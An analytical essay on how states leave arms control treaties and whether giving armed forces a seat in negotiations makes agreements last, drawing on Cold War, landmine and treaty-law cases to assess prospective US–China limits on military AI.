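In October 2023 Putin said that Russia "could theoretically" revoke its ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, since the United States had never ratified it. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin signs bill revoking Russia’s ratification of the Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into law* (2023) reports that members of the Duma then introduced the bill. The 1995 law makes the Duma ask the president for his views when deputies propose ending a treaty, but this is little obstacle if he suggested ending the treaty himself. The Duma passed the bill by 415 votes to none on 18 October, according to VOA (2023). The upper house approved it by 156 to none a week later, and Putin signed it on 2 November.

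Revoking ratification gained the armed forces little legally, because the treaty has never entered into force and Russia remains a signatory. Kuramitsu (2023) reports in *Russia ‘Deratifies’ Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that Russian officials promised to keep operating the country's 30 monitoring stations and observing a moratorium on tests. No state had revoked its ratification of this treaty before, and the 1995 law has no rule for doing so.

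In November 2025 Russia's defence ministry went further, publicly asking for more than Putin was ready to approve. After President Trump said that the United States would resume nuclear testing, the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, told Putin at a televised meeting that Russia should start preparing for full-scale tests at once. Putin asked his officials for proposals but did not order the preparations.

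### China's treaty law and its army

China's law on concluding treaties, *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 1990), has no separate procedure for leaving them, so an exit follows much the same steps as joining. The foreign ministry, alone or with another department, would take the proposal to the State Council, China's cabinet. If the treaty had needed ratification, the State Council would refer the exit to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, and the president would carry out the committee's decision. The law gives courts no part in this. China does not appear to have left a major arms control treaty since 1990, so outsiders cannot say how the procedure works in practice.

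A department can also conclude agreements in its own name on matters within its powers. It decides alone or after consulting the foreign ministry, then sends that ministry the signed text for registration. Only matters that are of major importance or concern other departments must go to the State Council. If China's defence ministry signed a routine memorandum with the Pentagon on testing military AI, it could probably end the memorandum without a vote and perhaps without an announcement. A foreign government that wants a firmer commitment should ask for one in the name of the People's Republic.

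The 1990 law gives a formal role to the defence ministry, which belongs to the State Council, deals mainly with foreign militaries and does not command the troops. The law never mentions the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The Commission formally consists of two bodies, one of the party and one of the state, which normally have the same members and are both chaired by Xi Jinping.

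According to China's State Council, regulations issued in 2022 require departments to report treaties involving vital national interests, including security, to the Communist Party's Central Committee before China concludes them. China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties* (2022) notes that the rules mainly concern the State Council and its departments. A proposal to leave such a treaty would presumably go to the party as well. Generals sit on the Central Committee and could object, but the party does not publish its deliberations.

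Outsiders have used a weapons test to try to judge how well China's army and diplomats coordinate. On 11 January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile, leaving thousands of fragments in orbit. An American magazine reported the test about a week later. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman reportedly said at first that he knew only what foreign media had reported, and the ministry did not confirm the test until 23 January. Stephen Hadley, the American national security adviser, wondered publicly how far up the Chinese government officials had known of the test and approved it.

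The delay is consistent with several explanations. The army may have told the foreign ministry nothing, or senior diplomats may have known and waited for the leaders to approve a statement, in which case the spokesman didn't know only because nobody had briefed him. President Hu Jintao chaired the Central Military Commission and very probably knew about the programme, which had run earlier tests, but he may not have known the date of this one. In January 2010 state media announced a missile defence test on the day it took place, which suggests either better coordination or that the leaders wanted publicity for that test.

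The 2007 test violated no specific ban, although Chinese diplomats had been promoting a treaty against weapons in space. Foreign governments can tell that the army fired the missile and that the foreign ministry was slow to explain it, but not who withheld what from whom. If satellites found a forbidden AI cluster on a Chinese base and the foreign ministry said it knew nothing, its answer would be equally hard to interpret.

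### Britain

Britain's Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets Parliament delay ratification of a treaty, but does not cover withdrawal. The government must normally lay a treaty before both houses for 21 sitting days. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, the government has to explain why it still wants to ratify and wait another 21 sitting days, and the Commons can repeat the vote indefinitely. The House of Lords can only force the government to explain. Ministers can skip the procedure in exceptional cases. The act also does not apply to the non-binding memoranda in which the defence ministry often records its understandings with other forces.

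The British government can leave a treaty under the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise in the name of the Crown. No law gives the defence secretary a special role in the decision, though the secretary can argue for leaving in cabinet. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled in the Miller case that ministers could not give notice of leaving the European Union without an act of Parliament, because leaving would change domestic law and remove people's rights. Most arms control treaties limit only the state's own forces, so the ruling would seldom stop ministers from leaving one.

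Parliament can better protect a treaty's limit by making it a crime to break it. The Landmines Act 1998 makes it an offence to use or possess anti-personnel mines. If ministers withdrew from the landmine ban, British soldiers who laid these mines could still face prosecution until Parliament changed the act. A statute that made it an offence to train an AI model above a treaty's limit, with no exception for the Crown, would protect that limit in the same way.

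### The landmine exits

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, they called it paramount to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" over weapons that could help defend NATO's eastern flank. LRT's *Baltics, Poland to exit anti-personnel mine ban convention* reports that they promised to remain committed to humanitarian law and the protection of civilians.

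The ministers could only recommend withdrawal. A release by the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence says that the four countries "announced their withdrawal", but also that the decision belonged to the president and the Seimas, Lithuania's parliament. The four countries did later withdraw. Finland's government announced on 1 April, two weeks after the ministers' recommendation, that it would leave too, according to Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines*. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had since destroyed about a million mines.

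| State | Vote in parliament, 2025 | Notice to the UN | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April, 66 to 14 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 8 May, 107 to 0 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 4 June, 81 to 1 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 19 June, 157 to 18 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 25 June, 413 to 15 (lower house) | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

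The military argument for withdrawal is that Russia never joined the ban and has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, where mines have slowed attacks by both armies. Small armies with long borders need time for reinforcements to arrive, and mines are a cheap way to gain it. Campaigners and the Red Cross reply that civilians make up more than four-fifths of recorded casualties and that mines go on killing for decades. They also doubt that anti-personnel mines add much military value, since the convention already allows anti-vehicle mines and mines that a soldier detonates on command. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay in the convention.

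Critics also fear that other states will abandon the ban as soon as they feel threatened. This seems their strongest argument, because a limit on weapons matters most to states that expect to fight. But the ministers wanted the option to lay mines, without promising to lay them in peacetime, and a state that waits until war begins to seek that option may be unable to get it.

Under the convention, withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a state that is in an armed conflict at that point remains bound until the conflict ends. Ukraine was already at war, so withdrawing would not have freed it. In July 2025 it declared instead that it was suspending the convention. Several parties objected that the text does not allow suspension. The wartime rule is supposed to keep the ban in force when soldiers are most tempted to break it, but it also encourages states that fear an attack to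 leave early. A CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would require a year's notice, so general staffs would have to decide even earlier.

Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. The Seimas voted to withdraw in July 2024 at the defence ministry's urging, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, twelve days before the ministers' statement on landmines. Lithuania had reported having no cluster munitions, so leaving gave its forces the right to acquire them. Poland had never joined the convention, but its prime minister, Donald Tusk, said on 7 March that the country was considering leaving it, according to *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025).

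### An exit that judges stopped

Courts have occasionally stopped an exit. In October 2016 South Africa's government, without asking parliament, notified the UN that it was leaving the International Criminal Court. The opposition sued, and in February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria ruled the notice unconstitutional because parliament had approved joining and therefore had to approve leaving first. The government revoked the notice in March, well before the one-year notice period ended.

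The judges objected only to the procedure, so a government with a parliamentary majority could have tried again. The long notice period also helped, because it let the court rule before the exit took effect, which the American judge in the ABM Treaty suit could not do. South Africa's army had no stake in the case, and judges may be more reluctant to intervene when a government cites an imminent military threat.

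### How often states leave treaties

Exits from treaties are uncommon, but counts of them differ widely. *Présentation La dénonciation des traités* (Couveinhes Matsumoto, 2022) cites Helfer's count of 1,547 denunciations of multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. A newer count based on the United Nations Treaty Series gives 572 unilateral exits between 1945 and 2010, against 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 treaties. The reason for the gap is unclear, but the larger figure may include states that left an old convention because they had joined its replacement.

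On the newer count, there was about one exit for every 130 ratifications. The landmine ban had about 165 parties in early 2025, so at that rate one or two would leave over several decades. Instead, no state left for 26 years, and then five gave notice within eight weeks. The five faced a common threat and four of them acted on a joint recommendation, so their decisions were not independent. The general rate is therefore a poor guide to whether an arms control treaty will survive a crisis, although it suggests that most states do not leave treaties casually.

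The counts also mix treaties on subjects such as labour and trade with the few that limit weapons. They leave out narrow readings, secret violations and suspensions, so Russia would appear as a party to the conventional forces treaty for the fifteen years in which it ignored the limits. Both counts cover only multilateral treaties, so they omit the American exits from the ABM Treaty and, in 2019, from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Those treaties were bilateral, as an agreement on AI training between Washington and Beijing would be.

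## Whether a seat at the talks makes agreements last

One remedy for military repudiation is to include the armed forces in the negotiations from the start. Officers who help write a limit know what it requires and cannot easily complain later that diplomats gave too much away. But they can block the limit or fill it with exceptions, and the armed forces may still turn against it. A serving admiral signed the Washington Naval Treaty for Japan, but the naval general staff still worked to end it.

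### What a leader can get accepted at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables. They bargain with foreign governments at one and with the groups at home whose support they need at the other. A leader's "win-set" is all the agreements those groups would accept in a yes-or-no vote. Two leaders can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

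Putnam defines ratification as any process, formal or informal, that a state needs in order to endorse or carry out an agreement. His example is a labour union that refuses to cooperate with an austerity programme its government has negotiated. By this definition, a defence ministry has a kind of vote on AI limits, even if the constitution gives it none, because it has to switch off the computers.

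Suppose the United States wants a high ceiling on AI training and would accept anything from 10²⁵ FLOP up, while China wants a low one and would accept anything up to 10²⁶. They can agree on any ceiling in between. If the Pentagon insists on at least 5 × 10²⁵, China must accept a ceiling at least that high or go without a deal. If the Pentagon insists on 10²⁷, no deal is possible. A stubborn defence ministry can therefore win its president better terms or prevent a deal, and the president has an incentive to exaggerate how stubborn it is.

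Putnam separates voluntary defection, in which a leader chooses to break a promise, from involuntary defection, in which the leader cannot get others at home to carry it out. Giving the defence ministry a seat at the talks mainly helps prevent involuntary defection, because the leader learns before signing what the ministry will refuse to do. It does little to prevent voluntary defection. Foreign governments may be unable to tell which kind of defection has occurred, and a leader who breaks a promise deliberately can blame the generals.

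At the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, the American, German and Japanese governments made difficult promises and kept nearly all of them. Putnam attributes this partly to a faction inside each government that already wanted what the other governments were asking for. If the same holds for military AI, it matters which officers attend the talks. A commander who considers targeting software unreliable may defend a limit that the head of a new drone command would resist.

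### When armed forces obey

In *Armed Servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver compares civilian leaders to employers and the armed forces to employees. The armed forces "work" when they do what the leaders want and "shirk" when they pursue their own aims instead, however energetically. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* notes that shirking includes foot-dragging and leaks to the press as well as open disobedience.

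Whether officers shirk depends on how far their wishes differ from the leaders', how likely they are to be found out, and whether they expect to be punished if they are. Feaver's main addition to the economic theory he borrows is that punishment is not automatic. A ministry that exceeds a training limit would face only a 10 per cent chance of punishment if it had a 50 per cent chance of being found out and its president punished one in five of the violations found. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares two American generals. President Harry Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur for insubordination during the Korean War, but President Bill Clinton kept Colin Powell after Powell helped defeat his plan to let gay people serve openly.

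Including officers in the talks can bring their wishes closer to the president's, or at least remove the excuse that they misunderstood the order, but it does not make a hidden training run easier to find.

The theory also explains why civilians find military advice hard to judge during negotiations. *Agency Theory*, an assessment of Feaver's book, compares a general to a car mechanic, who knows more than the owner about what needs repair and earns more if the repair is expensive. Similarly, a ministry that says limiting autonomous drones would lead to defeat in a war may be right, or may want the drones. Feaver wrote about armed forces that accept civilian rule and doubted that his theory suited countries where coups are a real danger. *Agency Theory* argues that the theory is still useful there. In Japan in the 1930s, though, civilian leaders had more reason to fear punishment than the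 officers did.

### What an inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is a trade-off in inspections. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival could attack it more easily. If no inspection meets both conditions, no agreement is possible, whoever takes part in the talks. Coe and Vaynman regard domestic quarrels over arms control largely as a symptom of this trade-off, because hawks on one side demand inspections that the other side cannot safely allow.

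Their mathematical model gives the condition under which a state will keep a deal without inspections. Leaving out the discount for delay, it is:

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to build the weapon succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the rival can offer for compliance, G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of an attempt.

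Let S be 6, G be 10 and k be 0.5. A battleship takes years to build, so λ might be 0.1. The right side is then 0.5 and the left side is at least 0.6, so the deal holds even if the rival has no chance of detecting an unfinished ship. For a training run that takes weeks, λ might be 0.5, and the deal then holds only if the rival has at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting the attempt.

Even this may be too optimistic for AI, because Coe and Vaynman assume that a state with a new weapon will reveal it as a bargaining tool. A ministry whose forbidden model finds flaws in foreign software would rather keep the model secret. If the ministry's success stays secret, the rival in the same example needs a 75 per cent chance of detection.

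The model fits the naval treaties of the 1920s well. Spies and newspapers could count battleships, so the treaties needed no inspections. Limits on armies and air forces did need them, and the British Admiralty objected, truthfully, that inspectors would see how low Britain's war stocks had fallen. The Admiralty was then a defence establishment with a strong voice in policy, and it used that voice to help prevent an agreement on those limits.

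Resisting inspection did Iraq much more harm. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to want access. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. A defence ministry that turned inspectors away from a classified AI cluster could also be wrongly suspected of hiding a violation.

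### The strategic arms talks

Officers on both sides had a seat at the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) from 1969 to 1972, but having a seat meant something very different in Washington than in Moscow.

Lieutenant General Royal Allison represented the Joint Chiefs on the American delegation, but Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was settling the main terms privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Gerard Smith, who headed the delegation, learned of the May 1971 breakthrough only shortly before Nixon announced it.

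The private channel probably made agreement easier, but it also led to a serious mistake. Kissinger had told Dobrynin that the United States could accept a freeze that left out submarine missiles. The Pentagon wanted them included, so he had to reopen the question, and the final agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 submarine launchers and the United States up to 710. A Pentagon official in the channel could have warned him earlier, though the Soviet Union was building submarines fast and might have demanded a high figure anyway.

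The Chiefs got around the secrecy through a navy clerk, Charles Radford, who copied papers from Kissinger's staff in 1970 and 1971. The copies reached the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Thomas Moorer. Nixon found out in December 1971 but reappointed Moorer the following year. By Feaver's account, Moorer had judged the risk of punishment correctly.

Soviet officers knew more about their country's weapons than Soviet diplomats did. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior officer on the delegation, reportedly asked an American not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of Soviet civilians. The two delegations worked largely from American figures for Soviet forces, so Soviet diplomats had trouble judging what their own country was giving up. A defence ministry could control an AI negotiation in the same way, without vetoing anything, if it alone knew how many AI chips it had.

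Despite all this, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that came out of the talks lasted for thirty years. Coe and Vaynman point to satellites as an explanation. A similar American proposal to freeze missile numbers had failed in 1964, when satellites could not yet count missile silos well enough. By 1972 they could, so neither government had to rely on what the other's officers disclosed. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration sought disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union in the same negotiation, so a general with little interest in disarmament might still support a treaty for the advantage.

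### Reykjavik

When Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986, they discussed two large cuts in nuclear weapons. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, worked through the night with Paul Nitze on the first, a reduction to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads on each side. The next day Reagan proposed abolishing all ballistic missiles within ten years. Nobody had consulted the Joint Chiefs, but the Pentagon's civilian officials were closely involved. Defence Secretary Weinberger had suggested abolishing ballistic missiles that summer, and one of his officials, Richard Perle, helped draft the proposal at the summit.

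Later that month the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral William Crowe, told Reagan that the Chiefs thought the plan too risky. Reagan ordered a study of how the forces could manage without ballistic missiles, and the idea faded. The numbers Akhromeyev and Nitze had worked out went into the strategic arms treaty (START) of 1991, which remained in force for its full term, until 2009.

Military support may not explain why the plan backed by a soldier survived and the other did not. The summit collapsed over testing missile defences in space, before the Chiefs had said anything, and abolishing a whole class of weapons was much harder than cutting their number. Crowe's warning probably helped keep the proposal from being revived. If the leaders had signed it in Reykjavik, the Senate would have heard the same warning at its hearings.

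### The Oka missile and the Soviet "Five"

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet government said the army's new Oka missile (NATO's SS-23) had a range of 400 kilometres, which would have exempted it. American officials thought it could fly further and wanted it included. Gorbachev agreed when he met Secretary of State Shultz in Moscow in April 1987, over the objections of Akhromeyev's staff. The army then destroyed 239 Okas, and officers resented it for decades.

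The Soviet leadership overruled its officers on inspections as well. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Politburo concluded that the military opposed inspectors mainly because they would expose waste and incompetence. American officials meanwhile backed away from their own demand for inspections anywhere at any time, once they considered what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories. The two sides settled on much narrower inspections.

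The treaty lasted until 2019, although the Soviet general staff had lost the argument over the Oka. It lasted partly because inspectors watched crews destroy the missiles, and the army could not rebuild them in secret without a factory, test flights and trained units. But the army had not given up everything. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it also had Okas, which Moscow had supplied before the treaty and had not mentioned to the Americans. Russia later built the Iskander, whose declared range is just under 500 kilometres. The United States left the treaty over the 9M729, a missile from the same family, though Russia denies that it broke the limit. Resentment over the Oka may have made Russian officers less willing to save the treaty, but so did the missiles that China and other neighbours were free to build.

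The Soviet government already had a way to bring officers into such decisions. Since the SALT talks, a group known as the "Five" had prepared positions on arms control. Its members were senior officials from the defence ministry, the foreign ministry, the KGB, the defence industry and the party's Central Committee. Specialists from the same bodies, the "small Five", drafted instructions for the negotiators. If the specialists could not agree, the question went to their superiors and finally to the Politburo. After the quarrel over the Oka, the leadership gave these groups a more regular role, and the General Staff helped prepare the positions that led to START.

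The Five could make officers share responsibility for a negotiating position, but it did not commit them to the agreement that resulted. In 1990, while the Five was still meeting, the high command transferred three divisions to the navy to keep their tanks outside another treaty. Lev Zaikov, who chaired the senior group in the late 1980s, also helped to coordinate the Soviet denials about germ weapons. A committee that includes the defence ministry can therefore also agree to deceive other countries.

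### What the armed forces add and what they cost

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which sets rules for warships and aircraft that meet at close quarters, is one of the most durable agreements between Washington and Moscow. Naval officers negotiated it and have reviewed it at regular meetings. They could judge better than diplomats how near a destroyer can safely pass. But both navies also had other reasons to support the agreement, since it took away none of their ships and neither wanted its sailors to die in a collision.

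| Case | Part the armed forces played | Their position | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, American side | A seat on the delegation, but the main bargaining took place elsewhere | Accepted it, with new weapons in return | Missile defence treaty lasted 30 years |
| SALT I, Soviet side | A seat, and control of the data | Accepted it | The same treaty |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Negotiated and reviewed it | In favour | Still in force |
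| Reykjavik, ballistic missiles | Joint Chiefs not consulted | Against | Never agreed |
| Reykjavik, strategic cuts | Soviet chief of staff negotiated | Accepted them | Became START, which ran its full term |
| Oka missile, 1987 | General Staff overruled | Against | Treaty lasted until 2019 |

The table may make inclusion look more effective than it is, because armed forces are more likely to join talks on limits they can accept, and those limits are easier to keep anyway. Suppose negotiators agree ten easy limits and ten hard ones, of which eight easy and two hard would last whatever the generals did. If the generals join only the easy talks, 80 per cent of the agreements with a military seat will last and 20 per cent of those without one, even though the seat made no difference. Six cases from one rivalry cannot rule this out. The Oka is the most useful of them because the military opposed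 the term and was overruled, and the treaty held for three decades.

Military consent also requires concessions, such as the safeguards of 1963 and the absence of limits on multiple warheads in SALT I. A limit on military AI that satisfied every service might cover only what none of them wants to do, but it could still be useful if it prevented accidents, as the naval rules do.

Excluding officers completely is also risky, because a president who never asks how the forces use AI may sign a limit that a ship's missile defence would break in ordinary use. A reasonable compromise is to consult officers early about what the terms would mean in practice and what inspectors would see, but leave the decision on the limit to the president. This would have helped Kissinger with the submarine missiles, and it would not have given the Soviet staff a veto over the Oka.

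### Who attends the US–China talks on AI

The public record names no representative of either defence establishment in the 2026 US–China talks on AI. Economic officials set up the talks. According to War on the Rocks, the American side proposed them when Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York before the September summit. China's commerce ministry said the first exchange took place within the two countries' trade consultations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports. The Chinese foreign ministry has also spoken for the dialogue. The possible topics Bessent lists in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* include AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, but not how the two armies use AI.

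Defence Secretary Hegseth went to Beijing with Trump in May 2026, the first Pentagon chief to accompany a president there since the two countries normalised relations in the 1970s, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026). The two governments agreed at that summit to begin new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). There appears to be no public account of whether Hegseth took part in that discussion, and no published list of participants for the exchange planned for November, so defence officials may have attended without anyone saying so.

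The American and Chinese militaries have their own talks, and their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* names the leading officials as Cynthia Karras of the Pentagon's policy office and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese army's office for international cooperation. The published accounts do not mention AI. A memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly because officials in the American administration disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

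The officers who would have to obey a limit on AI do not take part in the publicly known AI talks, and the publicly known meetings between officers cover ships, aircraft and telephones. The separation may be deliberate, since economic officials can discuss testing commercial models without exposing military secrets, and Beijing has cut off military contacts before when relations worsened. But the Shenzhen understanding concerns military decisions, and the crisis communication group already includes people who could work out what it means. The two governments could put it on that group's agenda without creating a new body.

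### Supports that do not depend on the generals' consent

A law that makes it a crime to break a limit raises the expected punishment in Feaver's theory, and it applies to the individual officer or engineer. In 1990, fifteen years after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States made it a crime to develop or possess biological agents or toxins for use as weapons. A chemist who kept a secret stock, as a CIA chemist did in the 1970s, could now face prosecution. Such a law is weaker if the evidence is classified or if the president ordered the violation.

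Independent inspectors could in principle avoid the problem of secrets by seeing everything and reporting only whether the state was complying. Coe and Vaynman warn that each side must trust the inspectorate to be impartial and to keep out the other side's spies, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that it would keep spies out. They note that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran put reactors and centrifuge plants under close watch but did not monitor the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They defend this omission because fuller access might have given the United States a list of targets. Negotiators of an AI limit could likewise agree to monitor civilian data centres closely and military ones lightly, though a ministry's hidden run would then be in the centres inspectors see least.

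Named points of contact are easy to set up, and they help most when neither side wanted the incident. The nuclear risk reduction centres set up by America and the Soviet Union began handling cyber crises in 2013, and in October 2016 President Barack Obama used the channel to warn Putin about interference in the American election. Contacts must also be allowed to speak. During the balloon incident of February 2023, Chinese officials did not take their American counterparts' calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in the Straits Times, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. A runaway cyber agent could do a great deal of damage in that time.

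The other party can also impose a penalty, as the United States did in 1991 when it refused to ratify the conventional forces treaty until Moscow counted its naval tanks. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, the threat of losing S deters a state from cheating, so S has to be worth something to that state. Threatening to withhold American chips, an obvious candidate for S, would give Beijing little reason to discipline its army, because China hardly buys some of them and already cannot buy others. In November Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it could buy under licence, while it tried to build its own, according to The Straits Times. Four days earlier Washington had tightened its restrictions further.
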